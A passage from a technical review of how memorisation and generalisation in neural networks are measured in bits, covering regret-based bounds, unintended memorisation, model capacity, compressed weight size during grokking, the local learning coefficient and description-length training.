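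Their bound on test errors has a more serious problem. It concerns m + n examples, which a random split divides into m for training and n for testing. Suppose the network makes no training errors and b test errors. The bound rules out b if a random split would put all b errors in the test set with a probability below

δ / (2N) · 2^(−2 · E[regret] / δ).

Here N is the number of possible splits, E[regret] is the expected regret and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. N appears because the proof has to encode both the weights and which examples were in the training set.

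If b = n, every test answer is wrong. Exactly one of the N splits puts all the errors in the test set, so the probability is 1/N. The threshold is 1/N multiplied by δ/2 and by a power of 2 that is at most 1, so it is lower than 1/N. The bound therefore never rules out a network that gets every test answer wrong, whatever its regret. For example, with four training examples, four test examples and δ = 0.05, there are 70 splits, and even with zero regret the threshold is 1/2,800, which is below the probability of 1/70.

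Training errors don't help, since they only raise the probability on the other side of the comparison. The bound for randomised training has the same problem, and it also includes the bits needed to encode the split between training and test pictures. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, encoding the split takes about 39,000 bits. The evidence that regret predicts generalisation therefore comes from the correlations rather than the bounds.

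### Bits stored about a single example

Regret and excess describe a whole training run, and calculating them requires the losses from early in training. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure how much a finished model retains about one example. A model that correctly gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the answer or may be able to multiply, so they subtract whatever a model with general knowledge could have predicted. They call the remainder unintended memorisation.

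Their definition uses the shortest possible description of the example, which no program can calculate in general. They estimate it from the probability p(x) that the trained model gives to example x and the probability r(x) that a reference model gives to it:

unintended memorisation = log₂(max(p(x), r(x)) / r(x)).

If an example takes 20 bits to encode with the reference model and 12 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 8 bits of it. If the reference model also encodes it in 12 bits or fewer, the estimated memorisation is zero.

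For the overconfident network's coin flips, a reference that gives both answers probability 1/2 is correct. The estimate is then log₂(0.97 / 0.5), or 0.956 bits per answer, and the total of 956 bits equals the regret. For the 1,000 answers that follow the parity rule, the estimate of unintended memorisation depends on the reference. It is zero bits if the reference applies the rule and 1,000 bits if the reference gives both answers probability 1/2, although the trained network is the same in both cases.

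Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by first using random data, where there is nothing general to learn. They trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each sequence contained 64 · 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

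Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues give about 3.6 bits per parameter as their main estimate. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random sequences. These figures are lower bounds, since the models might have stored more with better training, and the researchers caution that they may not hold for other architectures or data.

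Capacity shows only whether a network had room to memorise. The networks that learned three operations modulo 97 had about 14,100 training answers, which contain 93,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a transformer with as few as 26,000 parameters could store them all.

On ordinary text, the reference has to be another model. Morris and colleagues used one of the same size, trained on all of their data, and a stronger one that could be much larger. Measured against the stronger model, unintended memorisation first rose as the training set grew and then fell. Part of that fall comes from the comparison, because a small model trained on a lot of data predicts text less well than a large one. A weak reference has the opposite effect, so general knowledge is counted as memorised.

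The reference models' training data included the smaller training sets, so anything that both models had memorised cancels out. This probably matters little when the reference has seen so much text that it retains almost nothing about a typical passage, but it could hide the memorisation of unusual ones. Passages with rare words were the most memorised. A 20-million-parameter model trained on mostly English text could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from its first token.

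### An artificial language with an exact reference

An artificial language lets researchers calculate the reference exactly. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented one with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string has a five-token core, with one token each from categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, and one token from category U either before or after the core.

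An untrained model that gives all 60 tokens equal probability needs 6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits for a string. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, needs 1 bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six tokens, or 20.93 bits in total. If a model averages fewer than 20.93 bits per training string, it must have learned something about those particular strings.

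Memorising the training set can bring a model only 1 bit per string below that level on average. There are 100,000 possible cores, and the training set contains 50,000 of them, each combined with every U token in both positions. This gives 1,000,000 strings, so a model that had memorised the complete list and spread its probability evenly would still need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits for each. However, such a model can require an extremely large number of bits for strings outside the list.

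The researchers trained three transformers and tracked how many bits each used to encode training strings and strings with held-out cores. At first, both numbers fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models.

| Model | Later cost of training strings | Later cost of held-out strings | Share of training strings cheaper than a held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 dimensions | close to 20.93 bits | close to 20.93 bits | slightly above 50% |
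| 2 layers, 32 dimensions | below 20.93 | gradually rises above 20.93 | about 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 dimensions | furthest below 20.93 | rises far above 20.93 | almost 100% |

A rough calculation with the capacity figure fits this pattern. Recording which half of the 100,000 cores belong to the training set takes about 100,000 bits. The three models have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they can store about 7,000, 110,000 and 720,000 bits. The smallest model can't store the list, the middle one can just store it, and the largest can store it easily.

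Wang and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then generalise. Morris and colleagues had found that models began to generalise once the training data exceeded their capacity, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas the six-token study followed each model through a single run. Whether memorisation or generalisation comes first within a run also depends on the task, since networks that grok modular arithmetic fit their training answers long before they generalise.

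### Scoring an operation the encoder never learned

The held-out strings contain new cores but follow the same grammar. A network could learn the order from A to E once and use it for both positions of U, or learn it separately for each position. Either way, a held-out string would take 20.93 bits.

When the test data come from the trained operations, the measures in this section, like accuracy, can't distinguish separate rules for the twelve numbers from the six-place cycle. Both solutions can have the same training and test losses, and neither has any unintended memorisation relative to a reference that encodes the remainders. Their online codes may differ if one solution takes longer to learn, but the difference wouldn't show which network has which solution. Donoway and colleagues likewise note that models with a similar excess may have very different internal representations.

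A held-out operation can separate the two solutions. In the earlier example, a weighted sum was trained on the labels for 0 to 5 to tell whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six, then tested on 6 to 11. If the six training labels are encoded as a single block, they take 6 bits with any encoder, because the readout hasn't been trained yet.

| Encoder | Training loss (bits per answer) | Test loss (bits per answer) | Regret | Excess |
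|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six places | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Two separate rules, side by side | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One component per number | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

With separate rules, a weighted sum does best by giving "yes" a probability of 1/3 for even numbers and 2/3 for odd ones, which results in a loss of 0.92 bits per answer.

Regret is the same for the shared representation and the stored table, and the generalisation gap is zero for the shared representation and the separate rules. Only the excess distinguishes the shared representation from both alternatives, and it does so only when there are few labels and the test numbers are unseen. With 48 labels drawn from all twelve numbers, the stored table had the higher excess because its readout had more to learn. The best evidence of reuse is therefore a low test loss after a short online code, and the excess helps show whether the readout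 learned something general.

Donoway and colleagues summarise language model experiments that come close to this test, but leave the details to a companion paper. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured the information it needed to learn a related task. Teaching the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels brought the excess close to zero, as expected if the measure responds to learnable structure rather than the amount of training.

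They also trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, and looked for the point where this began to do clearly worse than training all the weights. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable weight for abilities the model already had, and at more than 1 bit per trainable weight for new abilities.

These experiments fine-tuned the models rather than fitting a readout to a frozen encoder, so the savings could come from anything the earlier teaching changed. Some of the savings may have come from general practice with arithmetic or the answer format. Teaching the model an unrelated skill first, in the same format, would show how much of the savings depends on what the two tasks share.

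## Compressing the trained network itself

An online code captures what a network has learned without describing its weights. A more direct approach is to compress the finished network and count the bits in the compressed file. This requires no record of earlier losses and works on any saved version of the network.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can calculate this length for every file. But a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on the complexity. A better compressor may lower the bound, but compression can't rule out a shorter description.

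### Why the number and size of the weights are poor substitutes

A network that has memorised 1,000 coin flips has as many weights as one of the same design whose weights are all zero, so the number of weights measures only capacity.

Another common measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. But a small weight can hold as much information as a large one. A weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 has about 1,000 possible values, or 10 bits, and so does a weight between 0 and 0.001 in steps of 0.000001. Weight decay narrows the range of the weights but doesn't limit their precision.

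The norm can also change when the network's answers don't. Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply the weights and biases feeding into a hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, every answer stays the same, but the norm will usually change.

### From weights to a file size

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured compressed size throughout training. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the pairs. Much of the information in such weights is noise left over from the random starting values and the random course of training. No general-purpose compressor can shrink this noise, so the researchers first made the weights coarser:

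1. Approximate each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column and one row and multiplied by a strength. Keep the strongest patterns until their strengths add up to a chosen share τ of the total. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, but ten patterns take only about 6,400 numbers. If the patterns would need more numbers than the matrix, keep the matrix.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
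3. Run the coarsened network on the training data. Reject it if its loss differs from the original loss by ε or more.
4. Compress an accepted network with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the size of the file.
5. Try other values of τ and Δ, guided by the earlier results, and report the smallest file.

In the main experiments, ε was 1, which is a loose tolerance. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability a network gives to the training answers could fall from near 1 to about 0.37, compared with 1/113 for guessing. The reported size is therefore the smallest found at which the network still roughly reproduces its training answers, whether it memorised them or learned a rule.

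### The rise and fall during grokking

With regularisation (additions to training that favour simpler weights), the size rose while the networks memorised their training answers and fell as they began to answer new pairs correctly. This pattern held for all four operations and at other values of ε. Without regularisation, the size also rose during memorisation but generally stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

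The timing of the fall is good evidence that it is related to generalisation. The comparison with unregularised networks is weaker evidence, because regularisation simplifies weights whatever the network learns. DeMoss and colleagues' regulariser combines weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on matrices that need many patterns. That penalty favours the same structure that the compressor uses to shrink files, so it's unsurprising that these networks had the smallest files. A useful control would be to train a regularised network on random answers. There would be no rule to find, so any fall in size would come from the regularisation alone.

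The absolute sizes are less informative than the changes. For addition, the training answers contain about 2,554 · log₂ 113, or 17,400 bits. The transformer has roughly 200,000 weights, which take 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression gives, which suggests something like 150,000 bits or more. A plain table of the training answers would be much shorter than that. DeMoss and colleagues also used the compressed sizes to calculate upper bounds on the networks' test error, but every bound was too high to rule anything out.

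### Two other measures of simplification

The linear mapping number, which Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Grokking as Compression*, describes what a network does to its inputs instead of how its weights look. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear function in each, so the number of regions is a natural measure of complexity. The linear mapping number extends this to networks with smooth units. For every pair of inputs, the researchers move from one to the other in 21 evenly spaced points and measure how close the outputs come to a straight line, from 0 to 1. These scores form a matrix. If pᵢ are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, then

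linear mapping number = 2^S, where S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with perfectly straight lines within each group and a score of 0 between groups, the result is 3.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, the composition of permutations of four objects, and exclusive or (XOR) on five-digit binary numbers, where an output digit is 1 if the two input digits differ. In all three tasks, the number decreased between memorisation and generalisation and was close to a linear function of the test loss. The weight norm had a more complicated relation to the loss. However, these results depended on starting the measurement at the first hidden layer. The values for the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation, so a researcher using either one would have missed the change.

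On XOR, the number rose again after the network had generalised, then fell a second time. The turning points were near 15 (5 × 3) and 20 (5 × 4). Liu and colleagues suggest that the network treated the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) either as one case or as two, giving three or four cases per digit. They haven't confirmed this by examining the network. If they are right, the network moved between two general solutions of different complexity, although XOR requires only two groups of digit pairs, equal and unequal.

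Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, studied a much larger transformer, with 48 layers, on the four operations modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, so that each weight took 2 bits, and cut the matrices into 4 by 4 blocks. Each distinct block has a known complexity score, which is low if many tiny programs produce it. A block that occurs n times adds its score once, plus log₂ n. The total stayed high until about step 1,000, dropped sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, the researchers could skip the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy, while skipping those in early or late layers ruined accuracy.

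| Measure | What it describes | Check that the simplified network works |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | Coarsened weights | Yes, on the training loss |
| Linear mapping number | How the original network transforms inputs | Not needed, since nothing is simplified |
| Block complexity | Patterns in 2-bit weights | None |

Sorting by value prevents weight decay from lowering the block score simply by shrinking all the weights in proportion. However, a network with only 2 bits per weight may no longer do arithmetic at all, so the score isn't an upper bound on the size of a working network. By all three measures, networks become simpler around the time they generalise, but none of the measures shows which operations use the remaining structure.

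### The local learning coefficient

A code doesn't have to specify the weights precisely if many nearby settings work equally well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of such settings shrinks as less extra loss is allowed. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the original is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a slowly changing factor.

Suppose a network has two weights, and its extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with extra loss of at most ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, and these settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

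Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to a two-part code. For n examples, they prove that some code exceeds the length of an ideal code, which uses the true probabilities, by about

λ log₂ n bits.

Each doubling of the data adds about λ bits for describing the model more precisely. If each of the d weights matters independently, λ is d/2, but it is lower in a network with redundant weights. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

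By the same reasoning, a network with a higher λ should need more bits per weight to stay within a given loss. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compressed each checkpoint until its loss had risen by 0.5.

| Compression method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
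|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise loss | Close to linear over selected checkpoints, R² of 0.98 or more |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but worse linear fits |
| Replacing matrices with fewer patterns | Mostly less compressible at higher values, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less tolerant of noise at higher values |
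| Adding noise of equal size to all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular for a comparison |

The fits for rounding are less impressive than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because the coefficient and the number of rounding levels a model needs both mostly rise as training continues. The researchers acknowledge that plots against the training step look much like plots against the coefficient. Comparing networks after the same amount of training on different data would be a harder test.

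The estimates are also uncertain. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, and the estimate depends on the settings of the method used to sample nearby weights. A rising coefficient doesn't show that a language model is memorising, because learning more grammar or more general facts can also require more precise weights.

### Training for a short description

If short descriptions favour general rules, training could directly minimise the combined description length of the network and the data. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that, for a simple formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules), the correct solution was not an optimum of the usual training loss. Adding an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights), an L2 penalty (on their squares), early stopping or dropout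 didn't change this. The correct solution was an optimum when they minimised description length instead.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. One language consists of strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, such as aaabbb, while others consist of balanced brackets or a small fragment of English. For each language, they prepared a recurrent network that gave every next symbol its true probability, then included it among the starting networks for further optimisation. A good training objective should keep that network or replace it with one at least as good.

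Their code writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 has a short code because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1,117/50,000. The code length doesn't vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps those with better scores. The table gives the gap between the final networks' test loss and the best possible value.

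| Language | Bits, correct network | Bits, shortest-description network | Gap, description length | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
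| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The unpenalised networks could grow to at most three times the size of the correct one. The gap can fall just below zero because the test contains only strings up to a certain length.

Standard penalties thus allowed networks to move away from correct solutions and fit chance patterns in the training strings. When the search could change only the weights, description length again did best overall, with gaps of at most 0.8%, but L1 and L2 were just as good for practical purposes on the two languages of counted letters.

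Gradient descent also moved networks away from the correct solution. The researchers could test it on only three languages, and couldn't use the description-length objective because no smooth version was available. In all three languages, L1 and L2 ended further from the best test loss than no penalty did, with gaps of up to 5.0%. But they used a single penalty strength for gradient descent, and a weaker one might have done less harm. The experiments show that optimising these objectives can move a network away from a correct solution it started with. They don't show that ordinary training with a description-length objective would find a correct solution.

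### When short and general come apart

A short rule can fit the training data and still be wrong, like the colour shortcut in the experiments with digits. Suppose a network learns remainders modulo 6 only from the numbers 0 to 5. "Answer with the number itself" is shorter than "divide by 6 and answer with the remainder" and fits all six examples, but it fails on 6 to 11. Random sampling makes this less likely, because a short rule that is often wrong will probably fail on some training example, but sampling offers little protection against errors on rare inputs.

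For the English fragment, the network with the shortest description took 414 bits, compared with 870 for the correct network, and encoded the training strings about as well. Yet it gave probability zero to a symbol that occurs in a valid test string. Its test loss would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced zero probabilities with a tiny positive number. This network scored better on the objective because its description was 456 bits shorter and its error barely affected how well it encoded the training strings.

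The opposite failure occurs when a network has learned a good rule but the compressor can't find it, so a large file is weak evidence of memorisation. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, their files were about twice as large and did not show the fall in size for networks that grokked addition and subtraction under weight decay. Using bzip2 without any coarsening gave nearly constant sizes throughout training.

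Even the exact Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't solve this problem. The training answers follow an arithmetic rule, so a short program can generate them, start from the same random seed and repeat the training up to any chosen step. This program can output the memorising network as easily as the generalising one, and it is probably shorter than either compressed file. The rise and fall in file size therefore reflects structure that low-rank approximation, rounding and bzip2 can detect, rather than the length of the shortest possible description.

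Compressing the representation instead of the weights doesn't rule out memorisation. Under the information bottleneck principle, a good representation keeps little information about the input but as much as possible about the answer. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives a counterexample. In a yes/no task with equally many training examples of each answer, an encoder could output 1 for every training input labelled yes and 0 for every one labelled no. This representation takes only 1 bit per input and contains everything about the training labels, so it satisfies the principle perfectly. Yet the encoder may have stored the labels one by one and be useless for new inputs. If the labels are 1,000 coin flips, the encoder has to contain about 1,000 bits of information to produce this 1-bit representation.

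Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues do prove that compressed inputs help when the encoder is independent of the training set. If the representation has an entropy of H bits, then

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to keep the difference between training and test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number is rarely practical. For H = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10²⁰. When the encoder learns from the same examples, even this guarantee disappears, because a low entropy doesn't limit which encoder training can choose.

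Yang and colleagues, whose work on regret appeared earlier, show that the information the representations carry about the training inputs has an upper bound with two parts. One is the usual information for a fixed encoder, and the other is the information that the encoder itself contains about the training inputs. The second part can't exceed the average length of a code for the weights. A short code for the weights therefore limits memorisation in the encoder, whereas a short representation doesn't. Tests on held-out operations largely avoid this problem, because the encoder never trains on the new labels.

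### Comparing joint and separate networks

The size of one network doesn't show whether two operations share anything in it. Two short, separate rules may take fewer bits than one complicated shared representation. To detect sharing, a researcher would have to compare a network trained on both operations with networks trained on each alone. If C is the compressed size, the saving is

C(A) + C(B) − C(A and B).

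The comparison needs several controls:

1. Use the same network design, training method and examples of each operation, with several random seeds.
2. Compress every network to the same loss on each operation it performs. A limit on the average loss would let the compressor sacrifice one operation to shrink the joint network.
3. Repeat the comparison with two unrelated operations. Any saving here comes from common overhead, such as the file format or the parts that read the input.
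4. Repeat it with two copies of the same operation, where a network that shares fully should need little more than C(A).

The networks of Csordás and colleagues that learned addition twice would be a good test of this method, because their joint size should be close to twice that of a single adder. A saving would still need careful interpretation, because each C is only an upper bound and the difference between upper bounds isn't a bound in either direction. Finding no saving wouldn't rule out sharing either, since in the earlier example with six classes, one version of the shared map offset its own size only at the sixth operation.

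A related approach measures what must be added to a solution to one task to solve the next. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) uses Kolmogorov complexity to separate the structure common to a dataset from the variation among its examples. On this basis, *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) describes the distance between tasks as the extra structure needed to solve the second after the first. This distance depends on the order of the tasks. A network that can compute the remainder modulo 6 needs almost nothing more to compute the remainder modulo 2, but one that can only compute the remainder modulo 2 still has to learn the remainder modulo 3 before it can compute the remainder modulo 6.

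Several studies come close to the joint comparison but don't make it. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) describes 60 related tasks with five task-specific numbers each. Encoding all 300 numbers together took 1,124 bits, while encoding them task by task took 2,591. But both codes describe the same jointly trained models, so the difference measures the benefit of sharing a code across tasks, not the benefit of joint training. *Multi-Task Zipping via Layer-wise Neuron Sharing* (2018) takes networks trained separately on their tasks, merges neurons across them and lightly retrains the result. This can reveal redundancy between the separate networks, but not whether a jointly trained network would have shared those parts on its own.

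The closest study is *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), which looks for the smallest network that can learn an arithmetic operation alone or together with others. For some combinations, joint training reduced the required size by a factor of 2 to 7. Networks 2.5 times smaller could learn addition when they were also trained on multiplication. Pairing addition with NADD, an operation that uses a similar algorithm but needs a different representation of the numbers, gave no reduction. Shuffling the addition table so that its answers had no arithmetic structure also removed the benefit of joint training.

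These results support the idea that common number structure matters more than a similar procedure, but they measure network size rather than compressed bits. A small network that performs both addition and multiplication also performs addition, so a network of that size could already represent addition, but training on addition alone failed to find the solution. The factor of 2.5 therefore measures how much joint training helped the search for a compact solution, not how many bits the two operations share.
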